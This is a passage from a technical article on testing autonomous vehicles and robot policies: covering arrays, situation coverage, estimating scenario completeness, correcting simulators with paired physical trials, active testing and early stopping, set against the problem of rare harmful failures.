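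Developers can prevent this by reserving tests for a condition they know about. If they set aside ten of 100 tests for fog that occurs 1% of the time, each foggy test counts for a tenth of its normal weight in the overall failure rate, as in importance sampling. Automatic reduction does not prevent the problem unless it takes the weather into account. The method for clustering simulated roads compares the shape of the bends and the car's movements, so it would treat a foggy drive that went smoothly as a duplicate of a clear one.

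### A stop sign in 2,028 scenarios

Testers can run every combination when the list of conditions is short. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. They used the CARLA simulator to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles an hour, and ran five image-recognition models on its camera pictures to detect the sign.

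The first set of scenarios used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and its compass direction. These were combined with four views of the sign: unobstructed, slightly hidden by an ambulance, moderately hidden by one, and camouflaged by a fire engine behind it. This gave 3⁵ × 4, or 972, scenarios. A second set of 1,056 had more extreme weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and a sign with altered colours and texture.

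The models had to recognise the sign while the car could still stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f),

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. On dry asphalt, with a reaction time of one second, this comes to about 26 metres. By that point the models' average confidence had to reach 0.75, and it had to stay there as the car came closer. This is a strict standard, because if one of the five models misses the sign completely, the other four have to average 0.94.

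Fog and the height of the sun had the greatest effect. In the first set, the sun's lowest position was ten degrees below the horizon, so the worst pairing amounted to fog at night. Many of the scenarios went well, and the table shows five that didn't.

| What was wrong with the sign | Weather and light | Average confidence at 26 m | Distance at which recognition became reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
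| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Cloud, rain, fog, night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered colours and texture | Clear | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colours and texture | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |

The ambulance caused a failure by itself, and adding four kinds of bad weather and light delayed recognition by only about two metres. The altered sign also failed in clear weather. A much smaller test set that included the ambulance and the altered sign would have found both problems. The tree result is harder to interpret because 0.70 is only just below the threshold, and there is no matching clear-weather result to show whether the tree alone would have caused a failure.

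The experiment also left out the important interaction between poor visibility and wet roads. It used the stopping distance on a dry road to decide whether each scenario passed, even in heavy rain. With the friction that Vassilev and colleagues give for wet asphalt, the car needs about 51 metres to stop. If fog kept the camera from recognising the sign until the car was 35 metres away, the scenario would pass, but on a wet road the car would run past the sign. Because fog affects the camera and water affects braking, a test of the camera alone can't reveal this failure, however many combinations it includes.

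### What the real car confirmed

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, with a human driver in control. At 10 miles an hour, confidence was high from about 28 metres away, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about ten metres and recovered at about seven. The stopping distance was six metres, so the car could still have stopped, but such a lapse might make the software release the brakes. At 25 miles an hour, all five models still missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres and recognised it reliably only at about 13 metres.

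These two runs support the finding that a partly hidden sign can delay recognition or make it unstable. They don't confirm the effects of fog or low sun, because no bad weather was reported in either run. This gap matters because CARLA simplifies weather and its images are not photorealistic. The five models were also trained on a general collection of photographs and used only a camera, while a complete vehicle might have other sensors or a map that shows the sign.

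Extra sensors help less when the same weather affects all of them. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests software that combines cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In its simulations, night affects only the cameras, whereas fog blurs the camera images and removes distant lidar points. The study also switches off cameras and lidar, but on a different data set from the weather tests, so these experiments don't show what happens when a camera fails in fog.

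### Every pair in nine tests

Vassilev and colleagues say that testing every combination is intractable for a longer list of conditions, and suggest random sampling or a search guided by the worst results. Another option is a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two conditions at least once. Covering arrays can also be built to do this for any three conditions, or more.

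Take four conditions with three levels each, which make 81 combinations. These nine tests include every pair:

| Test | Fog | Sun | Road | Camera frames lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | High | Dry | 0% |
| 2 | None | Medium | Damp | 10% |
| 3 | None | Low | Wet | 5% |
| 4 | Light | High | Damp | 5% |
| 5 | Light | Medium | Wet | 0% |
| 6 | Light | Low | Dry | 10% |
| 7 | Dense | High | Wet | 10% |
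| 8 | Dense | Medium | Dry | 5% |
| 9 | Dense | Low | Damp | 0% |

There are 54 pairs of values and each test contains six, so nine tests are just enough to cover every pair. Each test contains only four of the 108 triples, so the set covers 36 of them, or a third, and it covers a ninth of the full combinations. Test 9 combines dense fog with low sun, test 7 combines dense fog with a wet road, and test 3 combines low sun with a wet road. No test combines all three, so the set would miss a failure that needs all of them.

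Nine tests picked at random would include about 65% of the pairs and 29% of the triples. The array is therefore much better than random selection at catching failures that need two conditions, but hardly better at catching those that need three. A larger array of 27 tests covers every triple. For Vassilev and colleagues' first set, covering all pairs would take at least 12 tests and covering all triples at least 36, compared with 972 to test every combination.

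These numbers mean different things depending on how the testers divide up the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of software that answers questions about pictures, makes this point about treating the kind and strength of a change as one factor or two. For a car, if "weather" is a single condition with the values clear, fog and rain, no test can combine fog and rain, but the set can still cover 100% of the pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines the coverage of single values and of pairs in one weighted score, on the grounds that driving failures often come from interactions. With equal weights, a set that covers all the single values but only 40% of the pairs would score 70%, so readers need to see both coverage figures.

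### A hundred thousand runs of an indoor robot

Simulation can make it practical to test a very large number of combinations. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) tested the navigation software of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, on five indoor maps. They planned 20 runs for each of 5,480 configurations, or 109,600 in total. The robot covered 1,873 kilometres in 1,800 simulated hours, which is about a minute per run.

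The work took about seven hours on a rented cluster with up to 1,920 processors, or at most 13,440 processor-hours. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, that would cost about $670, or less than a cent per run. Building the maps and analysing 737 gigabytes of results would add to the cost.

They ran three campaigns. In the safety campaign, they put obstacles in the robot's way and counted a run as a failure if the robot came too close to one. In the robustness campaign, they added noise to the laser scanner's readings or dropped up to 15% of its messages, and checked whether the robot lost track of its position. In the performance campaign, they measured how far the robot strayed from the best path.

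| Campaign | Configurations | Runs analysed | Runs that failed | Share of failures from configurations that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,872 | 25,966 | 39% | 94% |
| Robustness | 1,792 | 31,450 | 17% | 33% |
| Performance | 1,816 | 32,323 | 1.9% | 35% |

The last column shows where a developer could save runs. In the safety campaign, a configuration that failed usually failed every time, so one run of each instead of 20 would have found most of the problems. In the robustness campaign, two thirds of the failures came from configurations that also passed at least once. As with flaky road tests, a single run easily misses such a fault, but 20 runs have only a 12% chance of missing one that appears in a tenth of runs. Cutting repetitions is therefore a poor way to save money on tests of sensor faults.

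It might be better to test fewer combinations. The robustness campaign used four levels of noise, four rates of message loss, and one or two laps of each route, or 32 combinations. Its 1,792 configurations are consistent with 56 routes, each driven under all 32. If so, 224 configurations would be enough to cover every pair of settings, counting the route as a setting, and the developer could still run each one 20 times. Pasch and colleagues leave pairwise testing to future work, so nobody has shown how many of the failures the smaller set would still find.

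The three analyses cover 89,739 runs, about 20,000 fewer than planned, and more than half of the missing runs belong to the safety campaign. Pasch and colleagues excluded runs in which the robot failed at start-up, which probably explains most of the difference. Excluding them is reasonable if the failures have nothing to do with navigation, but someone assessing the robot's safety would want to see evidence of that.

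### How many conditions a failure needs

The case for covering arrays rests on the finding that past software failures each depended on only a few conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions caused most failures, three or more caused progressively fewer, and none needed more than six. NIST calls this the interaction rule. If no failure needs more than t conditions, a covering array that includes every combination of t conditions will include the trigger of every failure.

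Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of a web server's failures came from a single value, and another 30% from a pair of values. They had not yet seen a fault that needed seven conditions to trigger it. According to Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing*, NIST cites several studies in which test sets 20 to 700 times smaller than the full set found just as many faults.

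Defenders of the method don't claim that testing every pair of conditions is enough. In the web server, a test set covering every pair could have missed up to 30% of the failures. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions and accepts that even this can't guarantee finding every defect. In the earlier example of ten conditions with four levels each, covering every combination of four conditions takes at least 256 tests (4⁴), and covering every combination of six takes at least 4,096 (4⁶). At $146 a run on the test track, these minimums would cost about $37,000 and $598,000. Both are far below the $150 million for testing every combination of all ten, but the larger set is practical for most developers only in simulation.

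The ambulance and the altered sign each caused a failure in clear weather, which fits the interaction rule, but they are selected examples. The first 972 scenarios include every combination, so researchers could use them to count how many conditions had to combine to cause each failure, then measure how many of those failures a smaller array would have found. That would be much better evidence for autonomous vehicles than data on web server faults.

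There is good reason to doubt that the rule fully applies to image recognition. In ordinary software, a specific combination of values often triggers a faulty line of code. Image recognition usually gets worse gradually, and several small losses can add up to a failure. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 in good conditions and must be at least 0.75. Dense fog, low sun and a wet, reflective road each reduce it by 0.08. Any two leave it at 0.79, which passes, but all three reduce it to 0.71, which fails.

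All nine tests in the array would pass, but testers who recorded the confidence as well as the result could still predict the failure. Each level of fog appears once with each level of every other condition, so the other effects cancel out when testers compare the average confidence in the three dense-fog tests with that in the three fog-free ones. The difference is 0.08. The same comparison gives 0.08 each for sun and road, and together the three differences predict a confidence of 0.71 for the missing combination. The prediction depends on the effects adding up, so the team should run that combination to check it. Recording confidence gets more out of a small test set, and the software already produces the measurement.

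### Conditions missing from the list

Covering arrays combine only the conditions someone has listed, which is the more serious objection to them. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives the example of a robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers who work from the software will test all three and may never notice that it doesn't handle snow. A covering array built from the same list would also leave out snow.

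Their alternative, situation coverage, measures the share of possible situations in the outside world that a test set includes. Testers start from the surroundings, such as terrain, weather and other road users, instead of the code or the written requirements. They can then require the tests to include every element, or every combination of several elements. Because they list the situations separately from the software, they are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes.

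Someone still has to write the list and decide which situations count as the same. This grouping relies on a second assumption, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis: the robot should fail in every situation in a category or in none. The hypothesis is doubtful for a category as broad as "fog", since a camera may work well enough when visibility is 200 metres but not when it is 50. Alexander and colleagues say a coverage measure needs a theory to justify its categories, and that nobody should rely on coverage alone.

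Broad categories also make high coverage easy to reach. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a list with only "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" can give 100% coverage. The paper distinguishes coverage from completeness, which is whether the driving data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports another objection from earlier work, that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to decide what coverage would be meaningful.

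Experiments have not shown that higher situation coverage, the share of situation categories that tests reach, finds more faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) divided situations into 216 categories by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its destination. Tests chosen for coverage reached about 80% of the categories, while random tests reached 36% in the same computing time. Both methods found all seven planted faults. In further experiments, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often tests revealed a fault.

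The planted faults were easy to find, though, and one random map in five exposed all seven. The car's software was also so immature that it had an accident in about a third of runs with no planted fault. Two of the planted faults appeared only while the car was overtaking. Tests chosen for coverage revealed these in 16 percentage points more of their runs, probably because they included longer journeys. This suggests that choosing tests for coverage helps to find faults in rare situations, but the experiment is too crude to confirm it.

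Proma and Alexander (2023) tested subtler faults in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*. They repeated an experiment from *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), in which a simulated car met another vehicle at a junction in varying weather. One fault raised the confidence the car needed to recognise the other vehicle from 0.70 to 0.80, instead of the 0.95 used in the earlier study. They expected coverage to help, but random tests again produced more failures. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), a systematic grid and random tests of a robot motion planner had similar failure rates despite very different coverage.

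These results are a good reason not to treat a coverage percentage as a measure of safety. They are weaker evidence against using coverage to keep rare conditions in the test set, because many failures can come from one common fault. If random tests reveal the same fault 50 times, and systematic tests reveal it 20 times but also reveal a second fault that appears only in fog, the systematic set is more useful to the developer.

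RoboVAST provides better evidence that the choice of list matters. The robot failed most often at corners, in doorways and near walls, and rarely in open areas. The navigation software's own system tests use a single map, so they could miss failures that depend on the shape of a building, even if they varied sensor noise thoroughly.

Developers can take some of the conditions to test from published catalogues. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides one, along with a toolkit for injecting faults. Developers can also use a language model to suggest cases. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) have one model propose scenarios and another criticise them, then use the simulation results to guide the next round. They aim to find scenarios that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, classes as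 unknown and unsafe, and they report finding more hazards than with baseline methods. But the models work from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, so they may miss whatever those documents leave out.

Some researchers shorten the list instead. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) applied instance space analysis, the method Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used on simulated roads, to 61 features of 28,946 driving scenarios. Their map showed regions that the tests had not reached. But they discarded features that correlated very weakly with the result, which can remove a rare condition. In their data, 45% of all scenarios were unsafe. If fog were present in 1% of the scenarios and every foggy scenario were unsafe, the correlation between fog and the result would still be only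 about 0.11.

### Estimating whether the list is complete

Recorded driving data can show whether common types of scenario are missing from a list. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they own every picture in a series. Each recorded scenario is a packet, and its type, such as a lane change or emergency braking, is the picture inside.

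The developer counts how often each known type of scenario occurs, then adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of attempts. If the real data contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, the developer can conclude that any missing type has a lower probability than the one chosen.

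In one invented example with 45 types of highway scenario, it took 46,561 scenarios to rule out, with 99% confidence, a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000. The formula for a run without failures gives almost the same number, about 46,050. The number is much higher if some known types are very rare, because the simulation continues until those have also appeared again. With such rare types on the list, ruling out a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence took 46,007 scenarios, while the formula gives about 3,000.

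A simpler check avoids this extra cost. The developer can finalize the list and then record new scenarios. If 3,000 new scenarios all fit the list, the developer can be 95% confident that the missing types together make up at most about 0.1% of traffic. This limit holds even if many very rare types are missing, whereas Hauer and colleagues' guarantee applies only to each type separately.

Like the formula for a run without failures, both calculations need independent, representative scenarios. Scenarios recorded on one summer day share the same weather, so recording more that day won't add snow. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The answer also depends on how the researchers define a scenario type. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025)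 applies the method to categories found by clustering, but if the clustering ignores weather, the results can't show that fog is missing.

The developer must also decide how rare a scenario type must be before the list can omit it. If each car met one scenario per mile, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet a one-in-100,000 type about 40 times a week. In the 45-type example, ruling out a missing type that rare would take about 513,000 recorded scenarios. Even then, the developer would know only that the type was on the list, and would still have to test the car in enough versions of it.

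## Robot arms and a small rover: spending a limited number of physical trials

Developers of driving software can run thousands or millions of simulated tests. Robots that handle objects depend more on physical trials, because simulators often model contact between objects poorly. The software under test is usually a policy, a learned controller that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Physical trials take so much of an operator's time that researchers run few. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, looked at 13 robot-learning papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals.

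If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the margin to about ten percentage points either way. Comparing two policies takes more trials, about 350 of each for an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. At the 2.4 minutes per trial calculated earlier, that is 28 hours of work for both policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, repeats a warning from Kress-Gazit and co-authors that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". It adds that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects are tested, so ten trials with each of ten objects are closer to ten tests than to a hundred.

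Researchers have recently proposed three ways to learn more from a small number of physical trials: using them to correct the results of many simulations, choosing each trial for the information it will add, and stopping as soon as the answer is clear.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Astronomers, for example, can use the technique to combine human classifications of a few galaxies with computer classifications of many.

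The testers draw situations at random from the range they care about and simulate all of them. They also run a random subset on the real robot, matching each physical trial to a simulation of the same object in the same place. These pairs show how far off the simulator is on average, and the testers add that error to the result of the large batch:

estimated real success = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

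where f is a simulated result, Y is a real one, N is the size of the simulated batch and n is the number of pairs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulations. In 50 further paired trials, it succeeds 41 times in simulation (82%) and 35 times in reality (70%). The simulator is 12 points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 12%, or 68%.

If the pairs are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is. But a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise, and can make it less precise than an estimate from the physical trials alone.

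Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and used up to 2,100 other digital objects for the extra simulations. They tested two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the experiment measured how well it handled everything else. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot-control model, which they had trained further on seven objects. Both policies could receive partial credit, for example for grasping an object without placing it. Each experiment used 60 pairs.

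| Policy | Correlation between paired results | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

A saving of 25% means that 60 pairs gave as narrow an interval as about 80 physical results would have without simulation. For the tomato policy, each result was the average of five trials with one object, so the 60 pairs took 300 physical trials.

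In the first experiment, the difference between real and simulated scores had about half the variance of the real scores, so with enough data the method could have saved nearly half of the trials. It saved about a quarter, probably because an interval guaranteed to hold for small samples has to allow for a wider range of values once it includes the correction. More simulation doesn't remove this limit. In the second experiment, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

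In the third experiment, the difference varied twice as much as the real scores, so the correction added more noise than it removed. A simple case shows when the correction helps. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the policy succeeds half the time, a single real result has a variance of 0.25. If the simulator is wrong in a share d of trials, equally often in each direction, the difference Y − f is 1 in half of those trials, −1 in the other half and 0 in the rest, so its variance is d. The correction therefore helps only if d is below 0.25, so simulation and reality must agree on more than 75% of individual trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At 90% agreement, a very large simulated batch could save up to 60% of the physical trials. At 70%, the testers would need 20% more trials than without the simulator.

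The requirement becomes stricter as the policy improves. If the policy succeeds 98% of the time, a real result has a variance of only about 0.02, so simulated and real results must agree more than 98% of the time. A simulator that has the right success rate but can't predict which trials will fail would agree with reality 96% of the time, which isn't enough. SureSim therefore helps least with reliable robots, unless the simulator can predict their few remaining failures.

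Testers could give a weak simulator less weight, but they would have to estimate that weight from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tried a related technique, control variates, and found signs that its intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduces a test platform called MetaFine, checked this kind of correction against a much larger physical sample. In 300 real trials, a newer version of π₀ grasped a letter-shaped object 65% of the time. Three sets of 20 physical trials gave 75%, 55% and 75%. After correction with 1,000 simulations, the same sets gave 70%, 66% and 71%, so the average error fell from ten points to four. For the original π₀, the average error fell from about five points to three. But three sets per policy are too few to measure how many physical trials the correction saves. The corrected figures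 also differ from each other by one and four points, which 20 pass-or-fail pairs cannot produce, so the simulated results were probably averages or partial scores.

### Choosing the next trial

SureSim chooses its physical trials at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses active testing, which chooses each trial based on the earlier ones, and it uses no simulator. A statistical model estimates from the completed trials how well the policy performs in different conditions, and the testers next run the condition that would improve those estimates most.

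One such model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. It measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²),

where each xᵢ is one factor, such as table height, and σ² sets the overall scale. The length ℓᵢ, which the model estimates from the data, determines how far that factor can change before an old result stops being informative. Predictions are confident near completed trials and uncertain far from them. Another option is to train several neural networks on the same results and run the condition on which they disagree most while each is individually confident. Such disagreement suggests that the networks lack data, whereas doubt that they all share may come from randomness that no further trial can remove. This combination worked best overall.

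Liao and colleagues used π₀ on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. After leaving out positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap, they ran all 2,331 remaining combinations physically. Each trial took about a minute, so the full set took about 39 hours.

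The complete results made it possible to replay different ways of choosing 100 trials. Active testing started with 30 random trials and then chose the rest. It typically needed 60 to 80 trials to predict scores across all conditions as accurately as 100 random trials did. Its results also varied less between repetitions, which matters to a laboratory that will run the test only once.

The replay assumes that every trial is equally quick to set up. A laboratory using the method live might have to change the table height or move the camera before almost every trial, so the method could save less time than the reduction in trials suggests. The replay also assumes that a repeated trial would give the same result, and Liao and colleagues did observe consistent behavior.

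In Liao and colleagues' full set of trials, the object's position affected the score most, followed by the camera and then the table height. Arkhangelskiy found that a model called GR00T completed 58% of its work when the camera was on the same side as the target bin and 36% when it was on the opposite side. Liao and colleagues also found that the combined effect of two changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects. This supports the earlier suggestion that testers can predict an untested combination of fog, low sun and a wet road from smaller tests, but the evidence covers only average scores and three factors.

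Because the chosen trials are not a random sample, testers have to estimate the policy's success rate from the model. The model may be wrong if performance changes abruptly between neighbouring conditions. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* (a different paper from the MetaFine study, which shares its title) that active learning offers no rigorous guarantee when data are scarce.

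### Stopping when the answer is clear

Their own method, N-SCORE, compares two policies and lets testers check the result after every trial and stop early. Ordinary statistical tests require testers to fix the number of trials in advance, because repeated checks make it more likely that they will find a false difference by chance.

It keeps a running score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, the testers multiply it by

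1 + ξ × (new result − old result),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials. If the new policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it will ever reach 20 to one in 20. The testers can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs are enough. A pair that goes the other way halves X, and the new policy then needs ten wins instead of eight. Pairs with equal results leave it unchanged.

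Snyder and colleagues applied this to recorded trials from an earlier study, which had compared policies on five tasks with 50 physical trials per policy and task, or 500 in total. The best existing sequential method for pass-or-fail results would have needed 376 trials. With partial credit, N-SCORE would have needed 286, 43% fewer than the original 500. In simulation, it needed 598 runs instead of 2,000.

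Much of the saving comes from partial credit rather than from N-SCORE. Given the same partial scores, an older sequential method needed only 260 physical trials. With pass-or-fail results, three of the five physical tasks remained undecided under every sequential method. With partial credit, only one did, and its trials ran to the limit of 50 per policy. N-SCORE's advantage was clearer in a comparison of four policies with continuous scores, where it needed 1,419 trials and the older method needed 1,881.

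Partial credit also measures something different from success, because a policy that gets further on average may not finish more often. The 5% limit applies to the chance of announcing an improvement when the new policy is no better. The paper's formal theorem words it as the probability that a particular announced improvement is false, but that is a different probability, which also depends on how many of the policies a laboratory tries are real improvements.

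Arkhangelskiy gets more information from each trial by recording how long a success takes. By comparing the full distributions of these times, he could distinguish between the policies in each of two pairs with 25 to 30 trials per object. He calculates that a pass-or-fail test would need 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object to detect a difference of five percentage points in success rate. The best policy was about seven times slower than a person operating the same arm.

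### What simulators get right about robot arms

SureSim depends on how well a simulator predicts individual trials. Most studies of the reality gap instead measure whether the simulator gives the right average for each policy or ranks policies in the right order, which is easier.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 physical ones. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as in reality and 0 means no relation, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The simulator VLA-Arena scored 1 when the researchers reworded the instructions and 0 when they changed the lighting or image quality. Some of the disagreement may come from chance variation in the physical results. With five real trials per task, each policy had about 45 per type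 of change, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 points on its success rate.

The real robots' performance fell most with unfamiliar objects and second most with a changed layout. Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, changing the layout lowered performance more than changing the objects did, and SIMPLER didn't vary the objects. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena or SIMPLER to choose which condition to test physically could easily have chosen the wrong one.

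*DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones in all but one case, but the simulation still ranked the policies correctly. The simulator in *DreamFAR* (2026), which learned from data, tended to overestimate the real robot's progress. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that with learned simulators, the program judging the outcome can add further errors. SureSim can remove a steady bias of this kind, but not errors that vary unpredictably from trial to trial. In its third experiment, the simulated and real averages were five points apart, but the individual results were unrelated.

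Precise tasks are harder to simulate than general ones. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general handling tasks, but 0.84 overall once precision tasks were included. On easier tasks, the simulated robot could try again after a failed first attempt. When it failed to put down a pair of glasses, a precision task, the legs of the glasses could fold, leaving the policy in a situation its training had not covered.

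### Sixty trials with a rover

Few studies check a simulator's predictions one test at a time. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) did so in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* with LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. A neural network steered it around a track marked with coloured tape, using images from a front camera.

The researchers looked for small disturbances to the camera image that would make the rover leave the track. Each disturbance was up to ten round patches of noise covering less than a tenth of the picture. A search program added, moved, resized and removed patches, keeping those that changed the steering most for the fewest altered pixels. To avoid patches that worked on only one picture, it tested them on 51 images representing different situations. It also concentrated on the parts of the image that influenced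 the steering most. Thirty searches produced 600 disturbances, and about 70% of those from a typical search drove the simulated rover off the track.

Repeating all 600 disturbances on the physical rover would have taken too long, because each run needed manual setup, a battery check and a reset. After every recharge, the rover also had to complete two normal laps before testing could continue. The team chose 60 disturbances. Half had made the simulated rover fail: ten quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten slowly. The other half had not made it fail: ten altered few pixels, ten a moderate number and ten many. The team ran each disturbance once on the physical rover and twice in the simulator, which gave 120 comparisons.

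| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 simulated failures, 58 (95%) recurred on the physical rover, so a simulated failure was strong evidence of a real problem. Simulated passes were much less reliable, since 28 of the 59 (47%) failed on the physical rover. Because each physical run counts twice, those 28 missed failures may come from as few as 14 disturbances.

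Sohail and colleagues report that the simulator caught 67% of the physical failures. That figure depends on their having chosen equal numbers of simulated passes and failures. If the same error rates held for all 600 disturbances, roughly 70% of which failed in simulation, the simulator would have caught a little over 80% of the physical failures.

The different shapes of the two tracks, as well as the reality gap, could have caused the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, where an unsteady rover has less room to recover. The researchers chose different tracks to see whether the disturbances would work on both, which makes the 95% more impressive. But it also means that nobody can tell how many of the 28 missed failures a simulation of the real track would have caught. The simulated and physical tests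 also defined leaving the track differently. The simulated rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road, while the physical rover failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it.

Simulation and reality agreed in 89 of the 120 comparisons, or 74%. If the 60 disturbances had been a random sample, SureSim's correction would have been slightly worse than using the physical results alone, because the difference between simulated and physical results has a variance of 0.215, compared with 0.203 for the physical results. The simulator was still very good at finding failures for a developer to fix.

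These results suggest using physical trials mainly to repeat simulated passes, which had nearly an even chance of revealing a failure that the simulator had missed. Repeating a simulated failure will usually confirm what the developer already knows. Badithela and colleagues similarly propose concentrating physical trials where simulation and reality differ most, but leave this to future work.

### Average performance and rare harm

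A policy with a higher average score can still behave dangerously. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used software to check more than 23,000 simulated trials of household tasks against written safety rules covering failures such as spills and collisions. Between 6% and 21% of the successful trials broke a rule. Two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six points in how often this happened. Some policies without special training appeared safe in about 80% of trials, largely because they often touched nothing. When they did handle an object, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. Tests on a physical arm agreed only partly with the simulations.

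In Arkhangelskiy's physical trials, one policy triggered a safety stop in 12% of its runs, two did so in 3% to 5%, and a fourth, ACT, never did in about 150 runs. That many runs can rule out only a safety-stop rate above about 2%. But ACT dropped the most items outside the work area, so a combined failure rate would have hidden the difference in safety stops.

Certification often depends on harmful failures much rarer than that, and none of the three methods reduces the number of trials needed to rule them out. Suppose a robot causes no harm in 60 paired trials or in a million simulations. SureSim's correction and its estimated rate of harm are then both zero. But the simulator may miss some type of harm entirely, so the only upper limit on the real rate, about 5%, comes from the 60 physical trials.

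Active testing selects conditions in which the score is uncertain, and the scores used by Liao and colleagues measured progress, not harm. If an arm did something dangerous in one of the 804 combinations for a task, 100 random trials would have a 12% chance of including it. Active testing would not be especially likely to select that combination if its model assumes that neighbouring conditions give similar scores.

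Stopping early can weaken the evidence about harm. On one physical task, N-SCORE identified the better policy after 12 trials of each. Even if that policy had done nothing harmful in its 12 trials, its rate of harmful failures could be as high as 22%. To use such a comparison in a safety case, the developer would have to count harmful outcomes separately and keep testing long after it was clear which policy was better.

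## Boeing's Starliner: integrated tests left out before an uncrewed flight

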